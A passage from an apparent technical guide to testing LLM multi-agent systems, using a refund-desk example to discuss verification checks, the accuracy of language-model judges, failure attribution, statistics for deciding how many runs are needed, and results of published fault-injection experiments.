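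A system can also check the result of each subtask. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) built VeriMAP, in which a planning model splits a task into subtasks, specifies and names the result each one passes on, and writes checks for each. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are plain-English instructions for another language model. A subtask fails if any of its checks fails. The agent then tries again, up to three times by default, and if the subtask still fails, the planning model writes a new plan.

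Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar system in which a general-purpose checking agent read each subtask's instructions and judged the result. Both used GPT-4.1 to plan and GPT-4o mini to do the work. VeriMAP solved 40.5% of a set of hard programming tasks and 41.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the other system solved 28.4% and 29.0%. A single GPT-4.1 agent with tools came close to VeriMAP, at 36.5% and 40.8%.

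For a tester, the errors made by the checks are more useful than the success rates:

| Tasks | Accepted a wrong result: general checker | Accepted a wrong result: VeriMAP | Rejected a right result: general checker | Rejected a right result: VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, easier | 13.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 18.6% |
| Programming, hard | 71.6% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| School mathematics | 12.8% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
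| Competition mathematics | 65.4% | 55.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Questions about news articles | 18.8% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 4.8% |

These appear to be shares of all tasks, because the general checker's 71.6% and its system's 28.4% success rate add up to exactly 100%. If so, the checker accepted every wrong program in the hard set. VeriMAP's checks caught many more wrong programs, but they also rejected about half of the right ones. On competition mathematics, they accepted roughly 94% of the wrong answers. Specific checks work well when code can test the result by running it, but much less well when checking it requires knowing the answer.

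A check needs the right information to catch a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to find a value of *x* that never solves an equation, whatever the value of another unknown, *a*. It proposed 2 and −2, but −2 always solves the equation. The general checker received only the latest step and accepted both values. VeriMAP's check also received the result of the first step and caught the mistake. Likewise, a check on the refund amount should compare the payment with the order database, because comparing it with the policy agent's message would miss any error in that message.

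### Questions that rules can't answer

Rules work on events, so someone has to decide which events a message contains. A call to the payment tool is unmistakable, but other messages are ambiguous. If the fraud-check agent writes "looks fine so far", that may or may not be a clearance. If the policy agent sends two notes and then writes "please ignore my last note about the lamp", it is unclear which note it has withdrawn, and a program that searches for the word "withdrawn" will miss the message.

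An evaluator can judge whether a message was adequate by giving it, along with the earlier messages its recipient had, to several people or fresh copies of a language model and asking what they would do next. If their answers differ, for example if some would pay and others would wait, the sender should have been clearer.

The other question is whether an agent's belief was reasonable given what it had seen. A reasonable belief can be false, and an unreasonable one can turn out to be true:

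| Payment agent's belief that it may pay | The belief was true | The belief was false |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | It has received an approval and a clearance | It has received both, but a withdrawal was lost on the way |
| Unreasonable | It pays early, and the clearance arrives later | It has read the withdrawal and pays anyway |

A result-only test passes both cases in the left column and fails both in the right. To assess the belief itself, the tester should show the judge only the company's policy and what the payment agent had received by that point. If the judge also reads the later clearance, the early payment may look sensible.

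*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 tools built at IBM to check a multi-agent system called CUGA. Some use ordinary code to look for strange characters, runaway repetition, invalid Python and facts that changed between input and output. Others use language models to judge, among other things, whether an agent followed its instructions and whether its stated reasoning matches its action. Language models also check whether outputs have the required structure, though ordinary code could do this more cheaply and consistently. The choice matters because parsing problems accounted for nearly 38% of the task failures IBM had seen in production.

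### How accurate language-model judges are

Mohammadi's support desk gives the clearest measurements because the right verdict is known for every run. A script handled each request correctly, then a program planted one mistake at a known step and replayed the calls. Four of the six kinds of mistake leave the reply to the customer unchanged, including issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, judged the runs in two ways. In one it received only the request and the reply, and in the other it received every step, with instructions to check each one. Eight rules written in code served as a comparison method.

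| Share of runs flagged | Reply only | Every step | Eight rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mistakes that leave the reply unchanged | 34% to 76% | 100% | 100% for three, 0% for one |
| The run stops early | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| The reply contains an invented promise | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Correct runs | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The reply-only judge caught none of the hidden mistakes, although the first figure makes it look as though it caught about half. It received the same input for the faulty run as for the correct one, and it flagged both equally often. Mohammadi therefore takes the share of faulty runs that a judge flags and subtracts the share of matching correct runs that it flags. On the hidden mistakes, the reply-only judge scores zero and the step-by-step judge scores one. A refund desk tester can do the same by showing the judge each disturbed run alongside a normal run of the same workflow.

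The judge read every step but still often missed invented sentences in the reply. It caught one, about a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of the 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. The reply needs a separate check, such as comparing every action it mentions with the actions in the trace.

Planted mistakes were also easier to catch than natural ones. When Qwen itself operated the desk, the rules and the outcome check flagged 13 of 60 episodes. A repeat run of the step-by-step judge flagged only six of those, although it had caught nearly all the planted early stops. The seven it missed each ended with a reply that read like a resolution. Stronger models would probably do better, but no model can find a mistake from the reply alone if the reply hides it.

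Judges can do even worse without clear instructions. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether τ-bench runs had failed, and it answered yes for 99% of them. Because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, that answer was usually right, but it didn't help distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The model's stated probabilities also ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance. A correct run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite message, so telling them apart requires checking the database.

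Cao and colleagues report a more encouraging result with GPT-5 as the judge, given both the policy and the expected actions. Human reviewers checked all 131 successful airline runs in which GPT-5 had found a violation and confirmed the violation in 94% to 95% of them. Most of the runs they reviewed were ones GPT-5 had already flagged, so the review doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

Raw agreement between two judges can be misleading too. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a temporal-logic check with a DeepSeek V4 Pro judge on 1,917 traces. Both decided whether an answer rested on the results of the agent's tool calls, and they agreed 77.6% of the time. But the rule said yes for 20.9% of the answers and the judge for 6.4%, so two unrelated judges with those habits would have agreed about 75% of the time:

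0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, so a tester should examine the cases where the judge and the rule disagree before replacing the rule with the judge.

A judge can also use the results of constraint checks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, which has a language model write the constraints that a correct run should satisfy, checks them at every step, and gives the list of results to a judge. This leaves the judge less of the raw trace to work through.

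### Naming the responsible agent and step

When a run fails, a developer wants to know which agent to fix. Researchers usually define the mistake step as the earliest step whose error led to the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the two standard measures for methods that try to find this step. Step accuracy is how often a method identifies the exact step. Agent accuracy is how often it picks a step by the right agent, even if the step is wrong.

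Naming the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than naming the step where the error occurred. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in which hand-built teams average 5.7 agents per trace. On this benchmark, a GPT-4o judge reading the whole trace at once named the right agent 60% of the time and the right step only 7% of the time, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Newer methods do better, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still found step accuracy well below agent accuracy for every method it compared.

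Part of the problem was missing information, because Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with full inputs, outputs and settings, and gave a judging agent different amounts of this material along with the correct answer to each task:

| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
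|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| The full trace, with the option of rerunning parts | 67% | 33% |

Step accuracy falls from 30% to 19% without what each agent received, and to 23% without the description of the task and the system. Even with all this information, the best method named the wrong step two times out of three. Human annotators also disagreed on some labels. Agreement between their first independent labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

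High scores on other collections may be weak evidence that a method can locate mistakes. On Naagarajan and Streif's τ-bench runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, even though it ignores the content of the run. Most of these failures were omissions in which the agent stopped too early, and the labels placed the mistake where it stopped. Only 66 of the 596 failures had an earlier action that made success impossible, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores content. Several published methods still clearly beat such rules on other collections.

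They found those 66 actions by replay, testing after each database change whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. A tester can use the refund desk's planner in a similar way, checking after each step of a failed trace whether any plan still leads to an acceptable outcome. The first step after which no such plan exists is the decisive one. When the desk pays a refund that the policy doesn't allow, the decisive step is the payment. If the notice agent never writes its letter, the planner finds no decisive step, because the agent could still write the letter at any point until the run ends.

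Injected faults make attribution easier because the tester knows where the fault began, but that doesn't determine which agent was responsible. Chen and colleagues assign responsibility according to each agent's job. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and didn't, they attribute the decisive step to that agent. Suppose a mock records agent reports that the $40 lamp cost $45. If the payment agent's instructions tell it to confirm the price and it pays $45 without checking, the payment agent is responsible. If no agent has the job of confirming the price, the developer should change the design before rewriting any agent's prompt.

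To test the diagnosis, the tester can restore the state just before the suspected step, substitute the correct action and let the team continue. If the refund then succeeds, the step probably mattered, although the team might have succeeded because its later actions happened to differ from those in the original run.

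## Deciding how many runs are needed and what a pass means

An oracle's verdict applies to a single run. The refund desk may handle a late fraud clearance correctly today and pay too early tomorrow, even if nothing has changed. In an experiment in *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose a mid-range model because it would show this variation, so a stronger one might be more consistent. The tester still has to decide how many runs to make and what it means if they all pass.

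### How many runs it takes to see a failure

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, and no run affects another. The chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that figure must be no higher than 0.05, so the number of runs is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

Suppose the fraud clearance arrives late in 1 of every 1,000 refunds, and when it does, the payment agent sends the money too early 30% of the time. If nothing else causes a failure, an ordinary run fails with probability 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, and the formula gives 9,985 runs. If a mock fraud check is late in every run, *p* is 0.3 and nine runs are enough. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex agent run at $5 to $15. At those prices, ordinary testing would cost about $50,000 to $150,000, while the nine runs with the mock would cost $45 to $135.

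The tester doesn't know the 30% rate in advance, so the practical approach is to choose the lowest mishandling rate worth detecting. With a forced trigger, detecting a rate of 10% takes 29 runs, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995.

### What a forced trigger leaves unknown

The nine runs don't measure how often clearances arrive late in real use, because the mock delayed every clearance. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) made the same point in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* about computers designed to keep working when a component fails. Injection experiments estimate how well a system copes once a fault has occurred. Engineers have to combine that result with the rate at which faults occur to estimate how dependable the system is overall.

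For one kind of trigger at the refund desk, the combination is

failure rate = *t* × *m* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

where *t* is the share of refunds in which the trigger occurs, *m* is the share of those that the team mishandles, and *b* is the failure rate without the trigger. Some invented figures show why a tester needs both *t* and *m*:

| Trigger | How often it occurs | How often the team mishandles it | Failures per 100,000 refunds |
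|---|---|---|---|
| Late clearance | 0.1% | 30% | 30 |
| Unreadable clearance | 1% | 2% | 20 |
| Duplicate approval | 0.02% | 50% | 10 |

The duplicate approval looks worst in injection tests but causes the fewest failures.

The estimated failure rate is proportional to *t*, so if late clearances are ten times as common as the tester thought, they cause ten times as many failures. Estimates of rare events are often that uncertain. If the tester finds 4 late clearances in 4,000 past refunds, the best estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.26%. With a mishandling rate of 30%, that means 8 to 77 failures per 100,000 refunds.

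If the desk fails in just 0.1% of refunds that have no trigger, the second term of the formula adds about 100 failures per 100,000 refunds, more than all three triggers in the table together. Fault injection cannot measure this rate, so the tester needs ordinary runs or production records.

### What a clean set of runs proves

Solving the same equation for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean runs:

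highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 50 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 clean runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation of this upper limit, where *n* is the number of runs. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a system that writes engineering models from plain English succeeded in all 604 test cases, which still allows a failure rate of up to about 0.5%. That limit applies only to the mixture of prompts and models in the experiment.

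Nine runs are enough to find a failure that occurs in 30% of runs, but not to show that a developer has fixed it, because nine clean runs after the fix are still consistent with a failure rate of 28%.

Multiplying the limit on the failure rate by the trigger rate gives a limit on failures across all refunds. If exactly 1 refund in 1,000 has a late clearance, 50 clean forced runs imply at most 5.8 failures per 100,000 refunds from that cause. In practice both rates are estimated, and two separate 95% limits don't give 95% confidence in their product. One remedy is to use a 97.5% limit for each. With 4 late clearances in 4,000 refunds, the limits become 0.26% for the trigger rate and 7.1% for the failure rate. Their product is about 18 failures per 100,000 refunds, about three times the first figure.

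All these limits assume that the oracle catches every failure, so a judge that misses some makes them too low.

### When 50 runs count as fewer

The formulas also assume independent runs. Some model providers store replies and return them when the same input arrives again. If all 50 runs receive one stored reply at the crucial step, the tester has in effect made one run, which rules out only failure rates above 95%. Runs can also affect one another through the desk's data. If nobody resets the database, the second run starts with the lamp already refunded.

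Bhardwaj suggests varying the temperature and random seed to get around stored replies. Changing the seed is reasonable, but by Dobslaw and colleagues' argument, changing the temperature changes the system being tested. It is better to turn off stored replies where the provider allows it, and to check that the traces differ.

Even if the 50 runs are independent of one another, they all use the same model version and share its weaknesses, so their result doesn't apply to the next version. If the provider updates the model halfway through the test, the tester has two small samples from different systems.

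Repeating the same request is the most common way to overcount independent results. Suppose the 50 runs consist of ten requests repeated five times, and each request either always works or always fails. That gives only ten independent results, and the highest plausible failure rate for new requests rises from 5.8% to 26%. Real requests usually fall between this case and full independence. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating every run as a separate problem made the typical confidence interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the typical model.

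Each programming problem needed a single reply at a low temperature, so results from a team of agents may vary more. For the refund desk, it still makes sense to run each request two or three times to see how much the results vary, then use the rest of the budget for new requests. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) add in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. For example, 5,000 runs of requests about cracked lamps won't show how the desk handles a missing parcel.

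### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Many teams use far fewer runs. In a July 2026 guide, Red Hat describes sending each query to a live agent eight times and requiring, for example, that it choose the right tool in at least 85% of runs, which means at least seven of the eight. An agent that chooses correctly 75% of the time would pass this test 37% of the time, and one that chooses correctly 90% of the time would fail it 19% of the time. Red Hat warns of false failures near the threshold. These error rates are acceptable for a cheap nightly check, but a pass is weak evidence for a release.

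AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, accounts for this uncertainty by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive". It calculates a 95% confidence interval around the observed pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a required rate of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

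AgentAssay can save runs by using the sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, to a running total, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. The test ends in a pass when the total reaches −2.25 and in a fail when it reaches 2.89. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass, and five straight failures to fail. One failure cancels out about six successes.

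These error rates don't hold if the tester stops as soon as the results look good. An early pass is also weak evidence about rare failures, since 20 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 14%.

### Comparing versions after a change

After a change to a prompt, model or tool, AgentAssay compares the new version's pass rate with the old one's. It reports a failure if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the tester chose. It reports a pass if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect one. Otherwise, it reports the result as inconclusive.

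Suppose the old refund desk handles all 50 late clearances correctly and the new one mishandles 4 out of 50. If the versions are equally good, Fisher's exact test gives a 5.9% probability of a split this lopsided, just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. A fifth failure would lower the probability to 2.8%. Bhardwaj's formula requires 215 runs of each version for a 90% chance of finding a significant difference when the pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%.

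The tester should also set the minimum drop well below the smallest drop that matters. If the minimum is ten points and the true drop is exactly ten, the observed drop will be smaller than ten about half the time, and AgentAssay will then not report a failure. This contradicts Bhardwaj's claim that the rule keeps its 90% detection rate in that case.

### How far to trust the claimed savings

Bhardwaj reports that early stopping cut the number of runs from 100 to 22. The experiment covered ten combinations of model and task, with 25 repetitions of each. Every run passed, so the test always stopped after the minimum number of successes. An agent with a pass rate near the threshold would need more runs. The experiment included no regressions, so it doesn't show whether the test would have caught one.

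AgentAssay can also summarise each trace as a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was. Bhardwaj reports that comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none. It is hard to tell how many of those detections were false alarms, because there was no deliberate change to detect. A fingerprint could still help a refund desk tester notice that the records agent has started looking up every order twice.

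The largest claim, a 100% saving, comes from analysing stored traces without running the agent. This can check old traces against a new rule but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, it can't test a new version of the agent, which has no traces yet. The experiments also cost less than a cent per run and didn't involve teams of agents, which Bhardwaj leaves to future work.

### Recorded replies and fresh runs

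Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a tool that replays a model's saved replies, much as *Chronicle* does. A replay generates no new model replies, so fifty replays of one recording count as one run in the formulas above.

After a failure, the type of fix determines whether the tester can replay recorded calls or needs fresh runs. Suppose the payment agent paid twice because it received two approvals. If the developer changes the payment tool to reject a second payment for the same order, one replay of the two calls is enough to check the fix, because ordinary code gives the same result each time. If the developer rewrites the payment agent's prompt, a replay can't test the change, because the recorded replies came from the old prompt. The tester has to do many fresh runs, each time restoring the starting data, injecting the duplicate approval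 and letting the model respond.

### A procedure for deciding on a release

The business owner of the workflow should set the limits before testing begins. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends a separate maximum error rate for each critical check, which prevents good results on minor points from hiding a serious weakness. At the refund desk, the tester can divide the accepted rate for each failure by the trigger rate to find how often the team may mishandle the trigger. If 1 refund in 1,000 has a late clearance, the limits might be:

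| Failure after a late clearance | Accepted rate over all refunds | Limit in forced runs | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money sent without a clearance | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 299 |
| Correct payment but no letter | 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 59 |
| Customer asked twice for the same details | 1 in 5,000 | 20% | 14 |

If the trigger rate could be as high as 0.26%, the first row needs about 770 runs without a failure. If other triggers can cause the same failure, the accepted rate has to be divided among them. For minor failures, the tester can allow one failure across all the runs, but has to decide this before starting. The second row would then need 93 runs.

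The test itself could go as follows:

1. Record the model version, prompts, tools and settings. Turn off stored replies and reset the data before each run.
2. Alternate disturbed runs with undisturbed control runs of the same requests, so that a provider's outage or update affects both. If the controls fail just as often, the late clearance isn't the cause.
3. Leave out runs in which the fault never took effect. Count a run that reaches the time limit without an acceptable outcome as a failure, as Arlat and colleagues' cautious estimate does.
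4. Block the release after any confirmed severe failure, without waiting for statistical significance. For the rest, compare the results with the limits. Send inconclusive results to a person, who can order more runs or restrict what the team may do.
5. Save every failure. Replay it to check changes in code, and make fresh runs to check changes in prompts or models.

Some limits will require more runs than the company can afford. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) addresses this by separating the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure causes harm once the safeguards have acted. If the payment tool itself refuses to send money without a clearance on record, a mistake by the payment agent causes no harm. Developers can test that refusal as ordinary code. The tester should still classify an unchecked payment as severe, because the safeguard could fail or someone could remove it.

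A pass also applies only to the version that the tester recorded. Srivastava proposes giving each test result an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change cancels only the results it affects. Srivastava has not tested the proposal, but the refund desk could use the handoffs between its agents to decide which results to cancel. A new prompt for the notice agent mainly affects the letters, because no other agent depends on its work. A new prompt for the records agent could affect every later decision, and a new version of a model that all six agents use would cancel every result. Because providers can change a model without notice, the desk also needs a small set of fresh runs every night, even if its own developers have changed nothing.

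## What fault-injection experiments have found

Testers can use published experiments to decide which faults to try first. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made one member of a team produce errors and compared different team structures. Later experiments by Jia and colleagues, by Zhou and colleagues, and with AgentChaos disturbed teams in other ways. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, which introduced MCP-Injector, and *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) disturbed the tools of single agents.

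| Experiment | Tested | Models | Disturbance | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Six teams | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | One faulty agent | 394 test items in four kinds of task |
| Jia and colleagues | Three teams | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 faults in prompts, outputs and messages | 815 tasks, run once per condition |
| AgentChaos | Four teams, one single agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Seed-1.8 | Failed or damaged model replies | 65 fault settings, seven benchmarks |
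| Zhou and colleagues | Three versions of one team | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | Lost, late or altered messages | 15,882 disturbed runs on 100 tasks |
| *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* | Single agents | gpt-oss 20B and 120B | Tool faults, mostly permanent | 1,350 runs, a third of them disturbed |
| Mazumder and Lia | Single agents | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini | 12 kinds of altered tool reply | 120 scenarios for each of five configurations |

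The models range from GPT-3.5 (2022) to several released in 2026. None is among the strongest of late 2026, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute success rates.

### The same lost message can be harmless or fatal

Zhou and colleagues built three versions of a team. In the sequential version, a planning agent sends a request to a worker, the worker gathers evidence, a verifier checks it and a decision agent answers. In the hierarchical version, a supervisor delegates to the worker and checks the evidence itself. The "flat" version works like the sequential one, except that the worker's evidence also goes straight to the decision agent.

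The tasks covered online shopping, website administration, Reddit, software repair and office work. Each combination of task, team, model and fault ran three times. In control runs, messages passed through the same injection code unchanged.

About 80% of runs with an injected fault failed, but some of those would have failed anyway. A better measure counts only cases in which the matching run without a fault succeeded. In those cases, the sequential and hierarchical teams failed about 97% of the time when a fault was injected, and the flat team failed 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

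The damage depended heavily on where the fault occurred. These are the success rates on administration tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash when one message was lost:

| Team | Request to act | Result from a tool | Handoff of finished evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 91% | 72% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 95% | 63% | 0% |
| Flat | 87% | 76% | 94% |

The traces show why the last two columns differ. After losing a tool result, the sequential and hierarchical teams could still fetch another one. They did so in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those succeeded, while the other 28 runs all failed. When the fault came at the evidence handoff, the agents had already finished browsing, and none of the 110 matching runs made another tool call.

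On the Reddit, software and office tasks, losing a request or a tool result made every matched run fail, because no later step fetched the information again. No stage is therefore dangerous in every workflow. The first message to drop when testing the refund desk is one that no agent will request again, such as a clearance that arrives after the orchestrator has stopped asking for it.

The most harmful type of fault also depended on the task. With the flat team, the failure rates were:

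| Tasks | Message with altered meaning | Message with part missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Reddit | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |

Scoring accounts for some of this. Several tasks required the final answer to be based on evidence that had actually arrived. In one Reddit run, the answer was right but three required evidence fields were missing, so the run counted as a failure. The refund desk's rule about clearances is similarly strict.

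### Failures that give no warning

A failure is silent if the team accepts a faulty message and continues. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of 8,335 failures with complete records were silent. That share depends on their mix of faults, so the figures for each fault are more useful. Failures caused by messages with missing parts were silent 76% of the time, compared with 26% for messages with altered meaning and 10% for stale messages. Lost evidence and missed deadlines caused no silent failures.

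AgentChaos produced a similar pattern by damaging the replies that agents receive from their language models. Agents usually noticed server errors and timeouts and tried again. The most harmful fault was truncation, which cut a reply to 30% of its length. Garbled characters were the only fault that lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points, probably because they are easy to notice.

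Truncation was also hard to diagnose afterwards. Existing methods identified it only 4.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that having a normal run for comparison improved the recognition of context overflow, where an agent receives more text than its model can handle, by up to 55 points. It did not help when recognising the fault required a judgement about meaning or policy.

Mazumder and Lia found the same weakness in single agents. Their tool first records a normal run, then repeats it with one tool reply changed. Each agent faced 40 scenarios in each of three groups:

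| Model | Tool fails openly | Tool returns bad data | Security attack | Total passed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both configurations | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Bad data could be stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the altered tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five configurations presented this figure as current, although the tool's reply included the year. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

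Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and regard the result as a hypothesis. The two team experiments, which used different faults and scoring, make it more convincing. Even a small set of tests for a refund desk should therefore include several shortened or outdated approvals.

### Why tool errors look mild in one experiment and severe in another

Most agents in *AgentCheck* handled explicit tool failures almost perfectly. But in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, the average task-completion score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, even though most of the injected faults were also explicit error messages.

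Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring. Mazumder and Lia pass an agent that admits it couldn't get the data. The other experiment gives high scores for completing the task, and about 90% of its faults were permanent. An agent can't complete a task if its only source of information never works, so some of the drop was unavoidable.

The completion score can also be too generous. In one run, an agent never called the unit-conversion tool and worked out every answer from memory. The judge, a language model, gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. The researchers recalculated the results, giving credit for fulfilment only if the agent had used tools reasonably. This increased the measured drop in fulfilment from 58% to 63%.

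The vague instructions that Jia and colleagues injected have a similar problem. One replaces "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". If the scoring still expects the original order, even a sensible agent can fail. Some agents recognised that a request was unclear but had no way to ask the user, which is useful to know about the design. The refund desk's tester should record the customer's outcome separately from whether the team reported the problem honestly.

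### Which team structures cope best?

The experiment by Huang and colleagues is the oldest of the six. Its linear teams passed work in one direction, the agents in its flat teams talked to one another, and its hierarchical teams had a higher-level agent. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. The researchers either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes directly into its messages.

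Hierarchical teams lost an average of 5.5 points out of 100, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 for the two methods, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The comparison is also uneven, because one linear team and one flat team did only the programming task, which was the most sensitive to errors.

Zhou and colleagues' results seem to contradict this one, but the two experiments use the team labels differently. With communication faults, Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team succeeded in 3.2% of runs, about the same as the sequential team's 3.3%, while the flat team succeeded in 53.0%. Their supervisor depended on a single worker, and their flat team had a second route for the evidence. In the older experiment, the higher-level agent could compare several agents' answers to the same problem. In both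 experiments, the best team had another source to fall back on.

The size of the flat team's advantage reflects the design of the experiment, in which five of the six main faults affected the evidence handoff and the injector left the second route untouched. When evidence was lost in that handoff, the flat team's success rate was over 66 points higher than either other team's. When the fault came before the two routes separated, the difference was less than one point.

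Pipelines did badly in AgentChaos too. These are the average losses on a programming benchmark, in percentage points:

| Team | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder, a pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD, a debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen, a coder and an executor | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC, which revises its work repeatedly | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

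These figures contradict the project page's claim that the ranking is identical for all four models. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with every other model. Only MapCoder's last place is the same for all four. According to the AgentChaos package page, a pipeline could lose up to 84 points from a single early fault.

Jia and colleagues attribute some large differences in fault tolerance to team structure. They measure the share of tasks solved without a fault that the team still solves with one. When they corrupted the plan, MetaGPT, a programming team that works in sequence, still solved as few as 44% of these tasks. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and repeatedly reviews its own answers, still solved over 89%.

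The two teams did different tasks, so the review loop may not explain the whole difference. Each task also ran only once per condition, and some tasks that succeeded the first time would have failed on a second run even without faults. This matters most for Camel, the web-shopping team, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks when no faults were injected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sensibly treats the choice of structure as a hypothesis for developers to test on their own systems.

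### Errors near the top and in shared information

A hierarchy is more vulnerable to a fault in its supervisor than to one in a worker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that an error injected at the supervisor of a LangGraph team caused failure throughout the system every time, while an error at a worker did so in 9.7% of cases. Huang and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction with MetaGPT, which scored 22.0 on programming when its product manager was faulty and 26.8 when its engineer was.

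Information that every agent receives is also a weak point. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), researchers injected errors into six team workflows that answered factual questions. An error in the shared task input reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input reduced it by only about 2 to 4 points. This is a good reason to test the refund desk early with false orchestrator messages and a misread customer request.

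Experiments have produced conflicting results on shared message pools, which let every agent read earlier messages. When Jia and colleagues removed important information, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes because agents could find the information in the pool. Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%. But *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, cites a study in which teams with a shared pool were the most vulnerable to spreading errors. The difference may come from the type of fault, since agents can recover missing information from a pool but can also all pick up false information there.

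### Retries and checks fix different faults

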